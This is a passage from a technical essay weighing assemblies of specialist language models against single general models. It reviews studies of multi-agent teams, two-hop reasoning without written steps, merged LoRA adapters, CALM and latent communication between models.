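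Voting helps only if each call is right more often than wrong. At p = 0.4, the formula gives voting with a lead of three a 23% chance of choosing the right answer, which is worse than a single call. Specialists that all lack the same connection between chemistry and law would make the same mistake, and voting would confirm it.

The puzzle was also ideal for handoffs, because the only information the next call needs from earlier steps is the position of the disks. In Anchan and Sen's model, a chain of a million steps can work only if each handoff loses about a millionth or less. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy and the division into steps, so their result shows reliable execution of a known plan. In an integration task, finding the plan is often most of the work.

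### Which tasks gain from splitting

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They tested 260 combinations, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and matched the computation available to each side. On financial analysis, where agents could research different sources in parallel, the average score rose from 34.9% for a single agent to 63.1% for a team with a coordinator, a relative gain of 80.8%. On planning in the game Minecraft, where each action changes what the next can use, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, which scored 56.8%. The best team scored 34.6%, and a team whose members did not communicate scored 17.0%, a relative loss of 70%. Differences on the other four sets were mostly smaller.

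The losses in Minecraft came partly from dividing work unnecessarily. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, which used up the shared budget. Forcing agents to divide a task can therefore hurt performance, but a better coordinator might have recognised that this task didn't need dividing.

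Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt once a single agent solved more than about 45% of a task set. This threshold comes from a statistical model that explained only 37% of the variation in results, so it is at most a rough guide. Teams gave only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many wrong final answers as single agents. The much larger error amplification figures they report, 17.2 times for teams without communication and 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator, estimate the extra computation caused by coordination failures.

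A well-chosen division of the work can do much better than an automatic one. Anchan and Sen cite a test by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which the transactions of several investors were buried in long price tables. Experts gave each investor separate agents, which raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, while automatic methods of dividing the work added at most 6.6 points. The experts' division raised the older GPT-4o's score only from 22.1 to 22.6. A fresh context does not help a model that cannot do the step, such as a specialist facing a step from another field.

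A chain therefore suits long tasks whose parts can be handled separately, while a single context suits tasks whose parts depend closely on one another. Suppose the factory had to check ten thousand past batches against a fixed vapour limit. The chemistry model would only have to pass one figure per batch to the law model, and starting afresh for each batch would keep the context short, so a chain of specialists might well beat one long conversation with a general model. The original solvent problem may take only a dozen steps, too few for a growing context to do much harm, but the temperature, running hours and legal class may all have to change together. A single context has the advantage there, provided the model knows enough chemistry and law.

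## How a single model combines facts from different fields

A general model stores its knowledge of chemistry and law in the same weights, and the claim against assemblies depends on the assumption that this lets the two interact. Researchers test that assumption with two-hop questions, in which a model needs one fact before it can look up the next. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, gives the example "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The number 86, which links the two facts, is not in the question, so the model has to find it first.

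The example crosses from biography to chemistry, but it is far easier than the solvent problem because the dependence runs only one way and the two facts to look up are clear from the question. If shared weights were enough for integration, a general model that can recall both facts should almost always get such questions right.

### Two lookups in one forward pass

A model that has to answer immediately, without written reasoning, must do both lookups in one forward pass. The layers run in a fixed order, and models seem to store each fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, explain that the second lookup can therefore fail if its fact is stored in an earlier layer than the first. For example, if the list of elements is in layer 10 and Tesla's age is in layer 20, the pass finds his age, 86, too late to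 look it up in the list. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would be in a usable order, so a model with no other difficulty would get at least half of these questions right.

Balesni and colleagues trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts that appeared in separate documents. For example, one fact might be that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models could state each fact, and could usually name the birthplace of Russ's spouse if they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Layer order alone cannot explain such a low score. The researchers also confined the first fact in each pair to the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second to higher layers, and this did not help.

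The models did succeed when both invented facts came from the same training document or were in the same prompt, and they often succeeded when one fact was invented and the other came from their original training. Having two facts in one set of weights is therefore not enough to ensure that a model can combine them, though it sometimes can. Press and colleagues named this shortfall the compositionality gap in 2023. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, note that the gap persisted in models of up to 175 billion parameters.

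### Facts in the prompt and facts in memory

Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, compared questions that rely on facts in a model's memory with questions that rely on facts in its prompt. They built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, for questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" They then tested three large open-weight models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, with reasoning switched off. For the memory test, they kept only chains in which the model could answer every fact correctly on its own. For the prompt test, they wrote the facts into the prompt under invented names, so that memory could not help, and mixed in sixteen decoy chains.

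All three models combined two facts from the prompt in 100% of cases, but they combined two remembered facts in only 37% to 64%. With four or more remembered facts, none exceeded 12%. Performance also fell as the models had to combine more facts from the prompt. All three scored at least 94% with three facts, but Kimi fell to 81% with four, 58% with five and 29% with six, while DeepSeek was at chance by five and Nemotron by six.

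A second test in the same paper suggests that this limit can come much sooner. The prompt listed the links in a random network of 50 to 60 points, and the model had to name a point exactly two links from a given start. The three models correctly named a direct neighbour 99% to 100% of the time, but a point two links away only 9% to 40%. Random guessing would succeed about one time in seven. This task is harder than following a chain because each point has about three links and the model must exclude direct neighbours. Integration tasks are probably more like the network than the chain, since one vapour figure may matter to several rules.

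Smaller models may be unable to combine even two facts from a prompt. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models from scratch, with up to 8 billion parameters, on one or two trillion tokens of text. The prompt gave the birth years of three people. For a second group of three, it gave no years and only named, for each person, someone in the first group with the same birth year. The model then had to complete a sentence with the birth year of someone from the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. Only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. When the prompt stated the year directly, every model scored at least 99%.

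In ImplicitHop, the models with perfect two-hop scores were much larger and had been trained further. Finding a fact in a text and using it to find another are evidently separate skills, and the second seems to develop much later. This could be a problem for an assembly of small specialists, because a model can know its own field well and still be unable to use one fact to find another.

### Why the second lookup fails

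In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong inside a model. They trained a small eight-layer model on invented facts and on two-hop questions that used 95% of those facts. The other 5% appeared only on their own. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions when the second fact came from the 95%, but it stayed near chance when the second fact came from the other 5%, even though it had learned those facts too.

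The first lookup usually worked, since the fifth layer usually contained the bridge. The failure was in the upper layers. Training on single facts had only taught them to convert an answer already found by the lower layers into output. A two-hop question requires the upper layers to start a second lookup from the bridge, and they could not do this with the facts in the smaller group because they had never been trained to.

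Running the same layers twice lets the second run treat the bridge as the subject of an ordinary single-fact question. This raised accuracy substantially, to 97% when only the second fact came from the smaller group and to 84% when both did. With natural-language facts from Wikidata, accuracy was between 62% and 79%.

In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) did not get this benefit from repeating layers. Their looped model answered at most 1.2% of questions about entities that had never served as a bridge in training. It had also seen far fewer two-hop examples for each fact, which may explain the difference. They then converted the bridge into the numerical form that a model normally uses for an input token before starting the second run, which is close to writing the intermediate result down as a word and reading it back in. Two of the three versions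 of this method scored at least 96%, but only when training counted just the final answer. With ordinary training on every token, the best version's accuracy peaked at 78% on average and then declined.

Practice with one set of facts may also fail to carry over to another. Karmim and colleagues trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models answered 97% of single-fact questions but only about 1% of two-hop questions. Adding two-hop statements about some of the people to the training data raised accuracy on new two-hop questions about those people to as much as 76%, but accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1% to 2%. If large models learn the same way, they will combine fields without written steps mostly where their training texts already combined them, and a new problem such as the solvent case would benefit least. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether long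 natural documents in which related facts occur together could replace this explicit practice.

The picture of one lookup following another may be too simple. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the layers of Llama 3 8B on four-hop questions that it answered correctly. On average, they could read the final answer from layer 4.2 but the first bridge only from layer 5.6. They did not find this reversal on two-hop questions. They propose that the model recalls many related facts at once and then selects among them. Models may therefore answer some long questions correctly by association, without working through the steps.

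### What written reasoning changes

Recent models have become better at answering two-hop questions without writing out the intermediate step, including questions that cross fields. Greenblatt's questions link ages at death, atomic numbers, US states and award winners, and the model must reply with only the answer.

| Model, without written reasoning | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
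| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model was at or near chance with four hops. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were measured with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, added after the question. Filler contains no facts but gives the model more tokens to compute over, and it raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46% to 60%. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt used a workaround, and he sees a small chance that its scores are much too high. Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4.

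With written reasoning, Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of the questions correctly, and more than 95% at every number of hops. It got 99.7% of the single facts right, so reasoning removed nearly all the difficulty of combining them.

Greenblatt also compared facts that a model can look up in parallel with facts it must look up in sequence. Without written reasoning, Opus 4.5 could add two remembered numbers, such as an atomic number and an age at death, 85.7% of the time. When it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum of two such numbers, it was right only 7.3% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. The extra lookup is easy on its own but cannot start until the sum is available, so a single forward pass has the same trouble with dependent steps as a team of specialists does.

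Written reasoning helps models recall facts as well as combine them. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models on two sets of mostly single-fact questions, where there was little to combine. Reasoning still produced correct answers that the models hardly ever gave without it. Some of the gain came from the extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, the model's accuracy on the harder set was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning.

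More of the gain came from the facts in the reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues extracted a short list of those facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the list to the same model with reasoning off. This recovered most of the gain. Reasoning also shares a risk with pipelines, because it was much more likely to end in a wrong answer when it contained an invented fact.

### Specialists that write into one context

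A general model that reasons in writing does part of what a pipeline does, because it turns remembered facts into text before combining them. Allen-Zhu, summarising earlier experiments, describes this as turning reasoning over stored knowledge into the easier task of reasoning over a context. In the solvent problem, either a general model or a chemistry specialist has to write the vapour figure into the context before a model can reliably use it in the legal reasoning.

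Current models combine facts much better from text than from memory, which weakens the claim against assemblies. Much of that claim's appeal comes from the idea that a single model can combine two fields in a way that text cannot reproduce. Suppose the chemistry specialist writes that the solvent gives off two kilograms of vapour an hour, and the law specialist writes that a plant emitting more than one kilogram an hour needs a permit. A model given both sentences faces the kind of problem that all three models in ImplicitHop solved every time. If the answer takes more steps, the model can write out intermediate results.

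A single model still has some advantage. When it continues its own reasoning, it can use the internal results that its layers computed for earlier tokens, while a different model continuing that reasoning has only the text. A general model may also come to rely less on written reasoning. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), a method that directly trains a model's internal intermediate steps brought two-hop accuracy close to that of written reasoning. Specialists that exchange only text could not use such a method for reasoning that passes from one model to another.

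*Trends in Integration of Knowledge and Large Language Models* (2023) describes an approach in which specialised models, trained on text from different domains, supply knowledge to a general model. In *A + B* (2024), one model was trained further on new documents and wrote background for each question. Another model, without that training, read the background and answered. In both designs, a general model reads the text and gives the answer.

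### Knowing what to ask and how to read the reply

The two-hop studies leave out the first part of an integration task, which is deciding which facts matter. A question about the birth year of the director of Jaws identifies the facts needed to answer it. The factory's question does not mention running hours, and neither specialist might bring them up, much as the agents in HiddenBench failed to share facts that only they held. A general model can sometimes supply such a fact without being asked. In the reasoning that Gekhman and colleagues examined, the model often listed facts related to the question, which helped it recall the answer. A chemistry specialist that reasons this way will mostly recall other facts about chemistry.

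Something also has to read what the specialists write, and small models can be poor at this. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, gave models passages containing the answers to questions they could not answer alone. The best of the four models in this test, with 7 billion parameters, answered only 14.6% of these questions correctly. When the same model was given passages for questions it had answered correctly alone, it got about 42% of them wrong. These figures probably overstate the problem, because Pandey ran the models in compressed form, scored exact wording, and required only that the passages contain the words of the answer, which does not guarantee that they supported it. More lenient scoring would raise the 14.6% to about 21%.

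A small model can do better when the text it reads already contains the answer. In *Noēsis* (2026), the system computes the answer beforehand and puts it into the text word for word, and a model with 2 billion parameters then reports it accurately. An assembly that relies on such a model must therefore combine the facts from different fields elsewhere.

It is less clear that the reader must be an expert in both fields. The models in ImplicitHop combined facts about invented people and places, so they cannot have relied on knowledge of the subject. If the specialists spell out every link, a reader with good general reasoning may need little chemistry or law. But knowledge does seem to help on longer problems. The models answered 36% to 71% of six-hop questions when the prompt gave the facts under their real names, which let them use memory as well. They answered 4% to 29% from the prompt alone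 and 2% to 6% from memory alone. Real specialists also leave links unstated. For example, a legal text may set one limit for "continuous operation", and the reader has to judge whether a process that stops for an hour each night counts.

The reader can follow an argument on any subject, a broad ability that no study here found in a narrowly trained model. An assembly with a general reader can still benefit from specialists that supply facts the reader lacks, but it is no longer made only of narrow parts. Such a reader is not hard to obtain, because anyone can download DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, which all combined two written facts without error.

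## Joining specialists through weights or internal activations

Developers can combine specialist models without having them exchange text. They can add together the weight changes from two specialists' training, build both specialists into one network, or feed one model's internal activations into the other. Both specialists can then contribute to a single forward pass, which a router or a pipeline does not allow, and neither has to select which facts to put into words.

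### Adding adapters together

Most of this research uses a kind of adapter called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Each layer of a model multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by a large grid of weights W. To tune the layer, a developer leaves W unchanged and trains two much thinner grids, A and B, whose product adds a correction:

h = Wx + BAx

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights, while A and B with an inner width of 16 hold about 131,000 between them. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) gives the basic formula for combining two adapters:

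h = Wx + λB₁A₁x + (1 − λ)B₂A₂x

Here λ, between 0 and 1, sets the first adapter's share. The sum makes sense only if both developers tuned the same base model, because training fits each correction to one particular W.

Some methods average the thin grids first and multiply afterwards. The result then depends on how each adapter splits its product between its two grids, which has no effect when the adapter works alone. Suppose every grid is a single number. An adapter that multiplies its input by 6 behaves the same whether it stores 2 × 3 or 6 × 1. If a second adapter stores 1 × 5, averaging part by part gives 1.5 × 4 = 6 when the first adapter stores 2 × 3, and 3.5 × 3 = 10.5 when it stores 6 × 1.

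*New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the trouble with combining adapters to this hidden choice. Its method first rewrites every adapter in one standard form, leaving the adapter's correction unchanged, and then lets a newly added skill use the patterns that older adapters detect without interfering with what those adapters produce. This protects the older skills, but it also means that the new skill can't influence them, and the solvent problem requires chemistry and law to influence each other.

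The shares can be equal, or a method can choose them. Arrow sets them separately for each token by comparing the token's internal state with the direction to which each adapter responds most strongly. Neither equal shares nor Arrow requires examples of the new task. *Atomic MathReasoner* (2026) does, because it searches for the shares that give the lowest error on sample problems and then trains a small router to predict a suitable mixture from a new problem's wording. *Latent Merger* (2026) uses a network that reads a document and generates an adapter holding its contents. It combines the network's internal codes for several documents before generating a single adapter from the result.

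### Two adapters and a two-hop question

*Position* (Chen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model with combined adapters can reason from facts split between them. One adapter was trained on who is married to whom and another on where people live, with 100 facts each in dozens of phrasings. The combined model then had to say where a person's spouse lives. The facts were made up, so none of the six base models (3 to 70 billion parameters) could have learned them in earlier training.

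Accuracy stayed below 10% for every model, even when the prompt asked for written reasoning. Putting both sets of facts into one adapter did not help, with scores between 0% and 8.8% in eleven tests with invented names. Models that Balesni and colleagues tuned on separate documents and asked to answer immediately had similar scores. Keeping the two bodies of knowledge apart therefore can't be the only cause of the low scores.

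Training on worked examples made a large difference. Each example first names the spouse, then turns to where that person lives, and then gives the answer. The table gives the range over the six base models when Arrow combined the adapters. The test questions used real names with false facts, and the extra examples were about invented people.

| What the two adapters learned besides their own facts | Accuracy |
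|---|---|
| Nothing | 1–9% |
| Worked examples, in both adapters | 74–95% |
| The same examples without the written steps | 1–12% |
| Worked examples in the spouse adapter only | 9–13% |
| Worked examples in the residence adapter only | 11–35% |
| Worked examples of other combinations, in both adapters | 43–92% |

The last row is the most encouraging for assemblies. The first adapter was trained on questions about where someone's spouse studies, and the second on questions about where someone's child lives. Neither was trained on questions about where a spouse lives. Developers of separate specialists might therefore make substantial progress toward combining them by agreeing on a common format for reasoning, without sharing their data. But each adapter still had to be trained to combine two relations, and the worked examples helped much less when the test questions were about invented people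 and places.

Averaging can also destroy knowledge that one adapter already has. Chen and colleagues trained a third adapter directly on the answers to the two-hop questions, and on its own it answered them all correctly. When the facts were entirely invented, averaging it equally with the other two reduced accuracy to between 2% and 41%. Arrow did better, scoring between 19% and 97%, and larger models generally scored higher.

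The results were similar for maths word problems. The researchers trained one adapter on ordinary problems and another on problems with an extra clause, then tested the two together on problems with two extra clauses. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics solved 68% of these without any adapter, 34% with the two adapters averaged and 27% with Arrow. A small general model improved, but only from 5% to 10%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the adapters, which were trained on solutions in prose, suppressed the maths model's tendency to solve problems with code.

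### What the theorem covers

Chen and colleagues also prove that adding such adapters will not answer two-hop questions in a simplified model with one layer. An adapter for a single fact works like a trigger. When the layer's internal state matches the pattern for "Narik, spouse", the first adapter raises the score of the answer "Frosk". When the state matches "Frosk, residence", the second raises the score of "Mumbai". The question "Narik, spouse, residence" partly matches both patterns, so both adapters respond, and the change in the scores is roughly

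a × (Frosk − old spouse) + b × (Mumbai − old home)

where a and b measure how closely the question matches each pattern. The right answer would raise only "Mumbai". Nothing in the sum takes "Frosk" as the input for a second lookup.

Giving the residence adapter a larger share would fix this one question but would not work in general. If that adapter also stores where other people live, it responds mainly to the word "residence" and raises the same mixture of cities whoever the question is about. The same argument applies to weighted averages and Arrow, which also produce mixtures of the same terms.

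The theorem covers a one-layer model, which has no later layer where a second lookup could happen. Real models have dozens of layers, so the theorem cannot rule out that one adapter finds the spouse in an early layer and the other uses the name in a later one. It also describes a single forward pass, so it does not explain why written reasoning failed. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that an adapter responds only to prompts similar in form to its training prompts, which fits the effect of the worked examples.

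The problem is far easier for two models that pass the spouse's name as text. The first gets the question "Who is Narik's spouse?" and answers "Frosk", and the second gets the question "Where does Frosk live?" Each adapter gets exactly the kind of question it was trained to answer. Some component has to split the original question, but here the wording makes the split obvious. *Adaptive Minds* (2025) uses adapters in roughly this way, with a base model that consults them as tools and combines their outputs over several steps. The failure of combined adapters is therefore evidence against mixing weights, but provides little evidence about assemblies that exchange text.

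### Why separately tuned models drift apart

Averaging two models' weights assumes that the weight in each position does the same thing in both models. This is true of two copies of a base model, but becomes less true as each copy learns its own field. In *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization*, Pari, Jelassi and Agrawal (2024) say that an assembly needs "compatible specialization", which means that its models must specialise but still share a language, like a mathematician and a biologist working together on a disease.

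They tuned one copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on mathematics and another on code, then measured the drift with centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares how two models organise the same inputs. For each model, it records how alike every pair of inputs looks in the model's internal states, which gives a grid K for one model and a grid L for the other. It then measures how well the grids agree:

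CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

HSIC centres both grids by subtracting their averages, multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. CKA is 1 if both models represent the same inputs as similar and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. CKA ignores rotation, so two models can score 1 while storing the same structure in different coordinates. Averaging their states would then fail, so a high score does not guarantee that a merger will work.

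As training went on, each copy improved at its own subject and the two became less similar. Pari and colleagues averaged their internal states and tested the result on problems that need both mathematics and code. The combined model improved at first, but further specialisation eventually made it worse. Mixing general text back into the training did not help.

Routers that chose a blend for each token did better than a fixed average, and better still when they could draw on neighbouring layers. But the best merged model's loss on the joint task was 1.17, compared with 1.04 when the researchers tuned the original GPT-2 on that task. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 31% and 35% for the correct next token.

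These results come from one very small model, and they don't prove that drift and merging performance are causally linked, since both changed as training continued. If the explanation is right, merging is especially unsuited to narrow specialists, because the models that have specialised furthest are the hardest to merge. Pari and colleagues conclude that specialised models should instead exchange information through a common space such as language, which is close to recommending a text interface.

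### Several experts in one network

A network can keep its specialists separate and choose among them at every layer, so that different layers can use different specialists for the same token, instead of one adapter per token. Mohta, Ak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Dynamic Routing Between Experts* with InternVL-2, a model that takes both text and images as input. They trained an adapter for each task, then froze it and trained a short list of numbers, called a gate, to match the internal states typical of that task. When the model runs, each layer compares the current state with all the gates and applies the adapter whose gate matches best. They trained each adapter and its gate only on data from that adapter's task.

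One test combined an adapter trained on maths problems in text with another trained on maths problems in text and images. The table gives the share of school maths problems answered correctly.

| Language of the problems | No adapter | Text adapter | Text-and-image adapter | Both, with routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 78% | 62% | 82% |
| Chinese | 57% | 62% | 58% | 64% |

Together, the two adapters scored four points higher than the better one alone in English and two points higher in Chinese. Both were trained for mathematics, so related skills can evidently add up, but none of the questions required using an answer from one field to reach an answer in another. In a separate test with four image tasks, combining the adapters reduced performance less in the 8-billion-parameter version of the model than in the 2-billion one. The larger version matched or slightly beat the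 dedicated adapter on three of the four tasks.

Cao, Wang and Aletras (2026), in *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains*, used full-sized components instead of adapters. They built law and biomedicine into one network in three steps:

1. In each layer they expand, they copy one of the layer's main blocks, the multi-layer perceptron, once for law and once for biomedicine. The original block stays as the general expert.
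2. They run 256 examples from each of the two fields, and 256 general ones, through the original model and train a router on the internal states. It learns to prefer the general expert for general text and to avoid the wrong field's expert for specialist text.
3. They tune the network on each field's data in turn, changing only that field's expert and the router.

With Llama 3.1 8B as the base, the average score rose from 60.3% to 69.0% on legal tests and from 66.2% to 68.4% on biomedical tests. With Qwen3-8B, the scores rose by 5.8 and 2.2 points respectively. Average scores on tests of general ability also rose slightly for both models.

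Two of the three experts run on every token, so random selection would include the right specialist 67% of the time. After tuning, the router included it 90% to 98% of the time. In networks that started with random routers and updated all their weights, the figure was 43% to 70%. These routers were mostly no better than chance, and some became worse because tuning made them favour the general expert.

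Cao and colleagues tested only questions that each belonged to one field, and their training could work against integration. For a legal text, it penalises any probability the router gives to the biomedical expert, but a case about a surgeon's negligence might need both the legal and biomedical experts. The two could still contribute at different tokens, because they share the network's attention components, which carry information between tokens. It remains unknown whether they would combine their knowledge that way.

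### Linking two frozen models

The clearest case of two models doing together what neither could do alone is CALM, a method that Bansal, Samanta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Augmented LLMs*, built with an older family of Google models, PaLM 2. It links a small specialist to a larger general model and leaves the weights of both unchanged. For every token, the system works as follows:

1. Both models read the question and the answer so far.
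2. After every fourth layer of the specialist, a trained projection converts its internal states to the size that the general model uses.
3. A trained cross-attention layer lets the general model search the converted states for whatever is relevant to its own state at that point.
4. The system adds what it finds to the general model's state, and the general model continues to its next layer.
5. The general model produces a token, which the system adds to the text that both models read next.

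In the main test, the specialist had memorised a number for each of 25,000 short strings, called keys, but could hardly do arithmetic. The general model could do arithmetic but had never seen the keys. Together, the two models had to solve sums written with keys, such as K1 + K2 − K3.

| Task | Specialist | General model | Joined by CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing keys with their numbers | 98.1% | 0.0% | 92.9% |
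| Sums written with numbers | 4.2% | 73.7% | 72.0% |
| Sums written with keys | 0.7% | 0.0% | 84.3% |

Bansal and colleagues trained the link on examples that covered only 20% of the keys, and it worked for the rest. A router could not have solved the sums with keys, because neither model alone solved even 1% of them. A text interface probably could have, since the specialist had learned to write out such sums in numbers and could have passed them to the general model. If the two models' errors were independent, that pipeline would have been right about 72% of the time (0.981 × 0.737). CALM scored twelve points higher than that. Training on the joint task may explain the difference, since CALM did better on sums with keys than on the same kind of sums with ordinary numbers.

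The gains were smaller on less artificial tasks. A specialist in languages with little online text solved 5.0% of school maths problems in ten such languages, while the general model solved 22.5% and the joined system 25.0%. Training the general model further on the language data raised its score only to 22.6%. On translation, CALM improved on the general model in 175 of 192 languages, but further training did slightly better on average.

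The exchange has to continue while the models write the answer. Over a larger set of 25 such languages, accuracy on the maths problems was 21.4% when the specialist processed the answer as it was being written and 19.1% when it processed only the question. The general model has access to the specialist's internal states, but the specialist receives information from the general model only through the text. A CALM system is therefore partly a text-based assembly, and like FusionRoute it includes a general model.

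### Passing internal states instead of words

Latent communication means sending internal states from one model to another instead of text. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 18 works on it up to July 2026. The sender can pass on one of three main kinds of state. Embeddings are the numbers that represent tokens at a model's input, and a blend of several can express uncertainty between words. Hidden states are the values a layer computes for a token. The key-value cache is the largest of the three and holds data from every layer about every earlier token. A receiver that gets the cache can use the sender's whole context as if it had processed that context itself.

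A system first extracts the sender's state and, if the models differ, converts it to a form the receiver can use. It then inserts the state into the receiver, for example by adding it to the receiver's own state or placing the sender's cache before the receiver's.

The appeal of passing activations instead of text is bandwidth. One token from a typical vocabulary carries at most about 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits, about as much as 2,700 tokens. But as Liu's survey points out, a message can have many tokens, and a richer state does not necessarily contain more useful information. The vapour figure in the solvent problem fits into a few tokens. A cache would also let the law model check the factory's original description for facts the chemistry model never mentioned, but so would forwarding the description as text.

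Internal states are also hard for a different model to read. Liu's survey classifies 17 methods by which models they can connect. Twelve assume that the sender and receiver are the same model, and three train a conversion between models with a common design. Only two connect models of different designs. One of them turns the sender's state into input for the receiver's image-reading component. The other trains extra layers that let a main model read the other models' states, much as CALM does. States of the same size can still be incompatible, for the reason Pari and colleagues give.

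Many of the reported gains are in speed rather than accuracy. Sending a state saves time only if

time saved > setup + size of the state / transfer speed + conversion + insertion

so a large cache on a slow network can take longer than a written message. Liu does not rank the methods, because the experiments used different models, hardware and text lengths.

All of these methods need access to the models' internals, which open weights provide. An open-release rule for narrow models would therefore let people combine them in more ways than by exchanging text, including ways that are harder to supervise, since people cannot read a cache as they can read a message. Aguirre proposes composite systems whose internal traffic humans can monitor. Such systems would probably have to communicate in text or add a readable record.

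### Shared base models and joint examples

Most of the successes depend on a shared base model, on training examples that already combine the skills, or on both. Mohta and colleagues needed no joint examples, but all their adapters were for the same base model. Bansal and colleagues joined two separate models, but both came from the PaLM 2 family, and the link between them was trained on joint examples. Chen and colleagues' adapters shared a base model and failed until they were trained on worked examples that combined the skills.

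It is easy to give specialists a shared base by fine-tuning copies of one open model, though such copies may not be truly narrow. AlphaFold and a model that reads contracts share no base.

Joint examples raise a different problem, because anyone who has them can also use them to tune a single general model, which worked better in Pari and colleagues' test. An assembly may need few joint examples, which could favour it. CALM generalised from a fifth of the keys, and Chen and colleagues' adapters handled a combination of relations that was absent from their training. But each test used only one way of combining, a sum for CALM and two lookups for the adapters. Chemistry and law can affect each other in many ways, and training a linked system on examples of one kind of interaction may not prepare it for the others.

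## What training on many domains adds

A developer with joint training examples can use them to link specialists or to train one general model. The better use depends on what a model gains from learning many fields together. It could gain in two ways, which have very different implications for specialists.

Training on many domains can add two things to a model. The first is transfer, a gain in one domain that comes from training on another. For example, legal texts might make a model slightly better at chemistry exams because they also teach careful reasoning. The second is an ability that appears only when both domains are in the training data. A developer can often make up for missing transfer by training a specialist on more text from its own field. But more chemistry text cannot supply an ability that also requires law, so a specialist trained only on chemistry will lack it. An assembly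 of specialists may still be able to reproduce that ability if its models exchange messages.

The constructed scores below show both benefits. Each model starts from the same general training.

| Further training | Chemistry exam | Solvent problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 |
| Chemistry | 70 | 5 |
| Law | 32 | 5 |
| Both | 72 | 45 |

Law adds 2 points to the exam score whether or not the model has studied chemistry. On the solvent problems, training on both fields gives far more than the two separate gains added together. The excess is the interaction:

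interaction = score(both) − score(chemistry) − score(law) + score(neither)

The interaction is 72 − 70 − 32 + 30 = 0 for the exam and 45 − 5 − 5 + 0 = 35 for the solvent problems. But a positive interaction does not always mean that a model can solve integration tasks. For example, mathematical text might improve programming only in models that have also read code, which would produce a positive interaction on a test of programming alone.

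### Synergy between kinds of training text

*Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) looks for both effects in 52 open models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters. It sorts the models' training text into eight domains (books, code, encyclopedias, law, mathematics, question-and-answer sites, science and the general web) and compares the models on 11 benchmarks.

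They started from a standard scaling law, which predicts a model's error L from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

L = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

L∞ is the error that remains however large N and D become. The researchers fitted the other constants separately for each benchmark. The data exponent β sets how quickly more text reduces the error. This law treats all text alike, so the researchers let each domain change the exponent. If domain k makes up a share uₖ of the text, the exponent on D becomes β + Σuₖγₖ. Text from domain k reduces the error on that benchmark faster than the baseline rate if γₖ is positive, and more slowly if it is negative.

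On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, γ was +0.47 for code and +1.34 for mathematics. But mathematics was never more than a few percent of the training text, so it could still contribute less than code. With 10% code and 2% mathematics, for example, code would add 0.047 to the exponent and mathematics 0.027. Text from books and encyclopedias reduced the programming error more slowly than the baseline. With domains included, the law explained 92% of the variation between models on HumanEval, up from 41%.

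In one series of models, the HumanEval exponent fell from 0.45 to 0.18 when the developers left code out of the training text. Ten times as much text removes about 65% of the error that depends on data at the higher exponent, and about 34% at the lower one. The effect is large, but it mostly shows that a model learns programming from code, which a programming specialist would have plenty of.

To capture abilities that need two domains together, Hamidieh and colleagues added a term for every pair. It changes the amount of text that the model behaves as if it had read:

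log D_effective = log D + Σ (γₖ + γₗ) σₖₗ sₖₗ

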